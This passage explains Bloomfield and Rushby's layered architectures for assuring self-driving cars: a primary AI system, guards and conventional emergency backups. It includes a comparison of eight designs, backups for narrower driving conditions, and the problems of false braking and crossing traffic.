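An AEB system of this kind may prevent more crashes than a simple radar, but it is a poor emergency backup in their sense. Engineers can't verify its network, which may have learned from images like the primary system's and so may miss the same pedestrians. If it takes its obstacles from the primary system's object list, it is another guard that depends on the shared world model. A car's AEB can therefore do better in safety tests while becoming harder to assure. A designer could use a learned AEB system for wide coverage and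 a simple lidar or radar system as the backup.

### Control, limitation and shutdown

Bloomfield and Rushby base their layered design on nuclear power stations, which usually have three systems. The control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant starts to leave its safe range, the limitation system corrects it while keeping it in operation. If the plant exceeds its safety limits, the shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety case depends on the shutdown system, which engineers assure to the level the plant requires. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

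In a self-driving car, the primary system would act as the control system. A guard, which might use AI, would act as the limitation system, for example by changing lanes early to avoid a doubtful object. The emergency backup would act as the shutdown system and brake only when a collision was close.

A car's backup has a harder job than a reactor's, because instruments in a reactor measure temperature and pressure directly, while the car's backup has to work out whether an echo comes from something in its path. Stopping also does not always end the danger. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is still in danger, and Bloomfield and Rushby point to Fukushima as a reminder that a complete reactor shutdown can be complex and need expert operators. The reactors there shut down automatically after the earthquake, but they still produced heat and melted when the cooling failed.

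### The eight architectures

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways to arrange these layers. A "Yes" in the last column applies only to dangers the backup can detect and deal with.

| Architecture | What it can stop | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI perception and planning alone | Nothing, if either goes wrong | No |
| 2. AI perception and planning with a conventional backup | Collisions that the backup detects, whether from a missed object or a bad plan | Yes |
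| 3. A guard on the primary world model, no backup | Bad plans | No |
| 4. A guard on the primary world model, with a backup | Bad plans, and missed objects that the backup detects | Yes |
| 5. A guard with its own AI-built world model, no backup | Bad plans, and objects that only the primary system misses | No |
| 6. One world model from diverse perception, shared by the planner and a guard | Bad plans, and objects that at least one perception system detects and the fusion keeps | Weakly |
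| 7. The diverse world model and guard of 6, with a backup | The dangers covered by 6, and missed objects that the backup detects | Yes |
| 8. The design of 7, with several specialised backups | The dangers covered by 7, with a response suited to the conditions | Yes, if the selection of backups is also assured |

Architecture 2 is enough for an unmanned aircraft that only has to stay inside a fixed area. For a car, engineers also have to show that the backup covers enough of the dangers and that people will tolerate its interventions. Architecture 4 makes those interventions rarer, and the diverse perception in architecture 7 adds some evidence that they will be rare.

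### Why a separate AI model adds little assurance

Architecture 5 gets a "no" even though its guard can catch a pedestrian the primary system missed. The guard's approval of a plan is only as reliable as its own world model, and nobody can justify a strict limit on the errors of a machine-learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, without some comparison between the two models, architecture 5 is no more assurable than architecture 3.

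Comparing the models would provide some evidence about both. A report that a lane is empty is more credible when two differently built systems both make it. Their disagreements show engineers where at least one is wrong. Architecture 6 uses such comparisons when it combines diverse perception into one model.

This conclusion concerns what engineers can justify and does not predict which car will have fewer crashes. In the earlier example, even a second channel that was less reliable in the same scenes as the first reduced joint misses elevenfold.

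The difference between "no" for architecture 5 and "weakly" for architecture 6 also seems too sharp. A company could replay recorded drives through the two separate models, count the objects that both missed, and use the count to support a modest claim about architecture 5. Separate models also protect against errors in fusion. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that a designer can also add a backup to architecture 5, which would make it assurable in the same way as architecture 7.

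### How a guard reduces demands on the backup

In the earlier example with 1,000 bad plans and 100 missed objects, a guard on the shared model would reduce the emergencies the backup has to handle from 1,100 to 101.

The guard reduces crashes by less than it reduces emergencies. Suppose the backup prevents 99 per cent of collisions from bad plans but only 90 per cent of those from missed objects, which are harder to detect. Without the guard, there would be 20 crashes, 10 of each kind. With it, there would still be about 10, nearly all from missed objects. The backup's overall success rate would also drop from 98 to 90 per cent, although the backup itself had not changed. Engineers therefore need to test it on the emergencies that get past the guard, not on a general collection of obstacles.

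The guard doesn't prevent the backup's own false alarms either. If the radar mistakes a steel bridge for an obstacle, the backup brakes even when the guard and the planner have worked correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby hope the extra layer will make interventions rare enough to be tolerable, but it can prevent only those triggered by real objects, so reducing false alarms requires a better backup.

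### Backups for particular conditions

One way to improve the backup is to design it for a narrower range of conditions. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the ODD into smaller "micro-ODDs", each with its own assured backup. A detector would recognise the current conditions and select the matching backup.

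They suggest forward radar with emergency braking for driving in traffic. At 10 metres per second, the car needs only about 11 metres to stop, so the backup could ignore echoes from beyond 15 metres. Within that range, a bridge 4.5 metres above the radar is at least 17 degrees above its line of sight, where a narrow beam should not pick it up. A backup for highway driving at 30 metres per second would have to respond to echoes from 71 metres away, where the same bridge is less than 4 degrees above the line of sight.

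On the highway, the backup would use cameras to look further ahead and would slow the car. If the cameras detected an obstacle from 165 metres, the car could stop by braking at 3 metres per second squared. Gentle braking also makes a false alarm less dangerous.

The camera software is the difficult part, because engineers can assure it conventionally only if it does not use AI. Bloomfield and Rushby give no example of such software that reliably detects obstacles at highway distances, and they expect software without machine learning to interpret a road scene only crudely. The traffic backup is therefore much closer to practical than the highway backup.

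Engineers must also justify confidence in the detector that selects the backup. Bloomfield and Rushby think its job may be simple enough to do without AI. If the detector mistakenly selected the traffic backup at 30 metres per second, the car would cover the whole 15 metres before the brakes took effect. Checking the selection against the car's measured speed would prevent this particular error.

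### Unsafe and unwanted braking

Emergency braking can itself cause a crash. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a truck that braked for no reason on a snowy Michigan highway, jackknifed and nearly hit the median. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports 18 complaints of false braking on Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in the travel lane. Heavy trucks are harder to stop safely than cars, but sudden braking on snow is risky for cars too.

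The risk of being hit from behind should fall as more vehicles have AEB. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) describes this effect at junctions where cameras make drivers stop suddenly. The spread of AEB gives less protection when the vehicle behind is an old van or a motorcycle.

A backup that waits until the last moment has to brake hard. The designer can make it act sooner, but it will then also react when the primary system is already handling the situation safely. Suppose a car is about to follow a bend at 15 metres per second, with a crash barrier 15 metres straight ahead. The planned path turns before the barrier, but the car would need 21.6 metres to stop, so the simple backup applies the brakes. To avoid this, the planner must slow the car to 12 metres per second before it gets within 15 metres of the barrier. Truck drivers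 have reported false braking for guardrails on curves, according to Land Line.

The primary system must therefore take the backup's behaviour into account when it plans. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that this makes separate development harder, because engineers have to design the layers together while keeping them diverse. The two systems needn't share a world model, since the planner can include the backup's braking rule without sending the backup any information about the road. But if the systems interfere with each other, a company may be tempted to switch the backup off, as Uber did with the Volvo emergency braking system in its car.

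### A few responses to many kinds of accident

A backup that brakes for obstacles ahead also doesn't cover many types of accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and autonomous cars may fail in other ways. Some harms don't involve a collision. San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, and a backup that stopped the car could make that worse.

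They also reply to the objection about the variety of accidents. However an emergency begins, the car has only a few possible responses in the last second, mainly braking and swerving. If a backup can detect something solid in the way, it doesn't need to determine whether the planner misjudged a gap or perception missed a van. A small set of such functions could be enough, provided engineers can show that the backup will always select and carry out a suitable response.

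The reply works well for a stopped van but less well for crossing traffic. Suppose two cars approach the same point at right angles, each at 15 metres per second. When the driverless car is 21.6 metres from that point and must start braking, the other car is also 21.6 metres away from it. The other car can still stop in time, and usually will. A backup that braked for every car in that position would cause constant false alarms at junctions, but one that waited for the other car to enter its path would brake too late.

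Swerving requires more information than braking, because the backup has to check that the space beside the car is free. A designer can keep the backup simple by limiting it to braking for objects already in the car's path. The safety case must then rely on something else to prevent collisions with crossing traffic.
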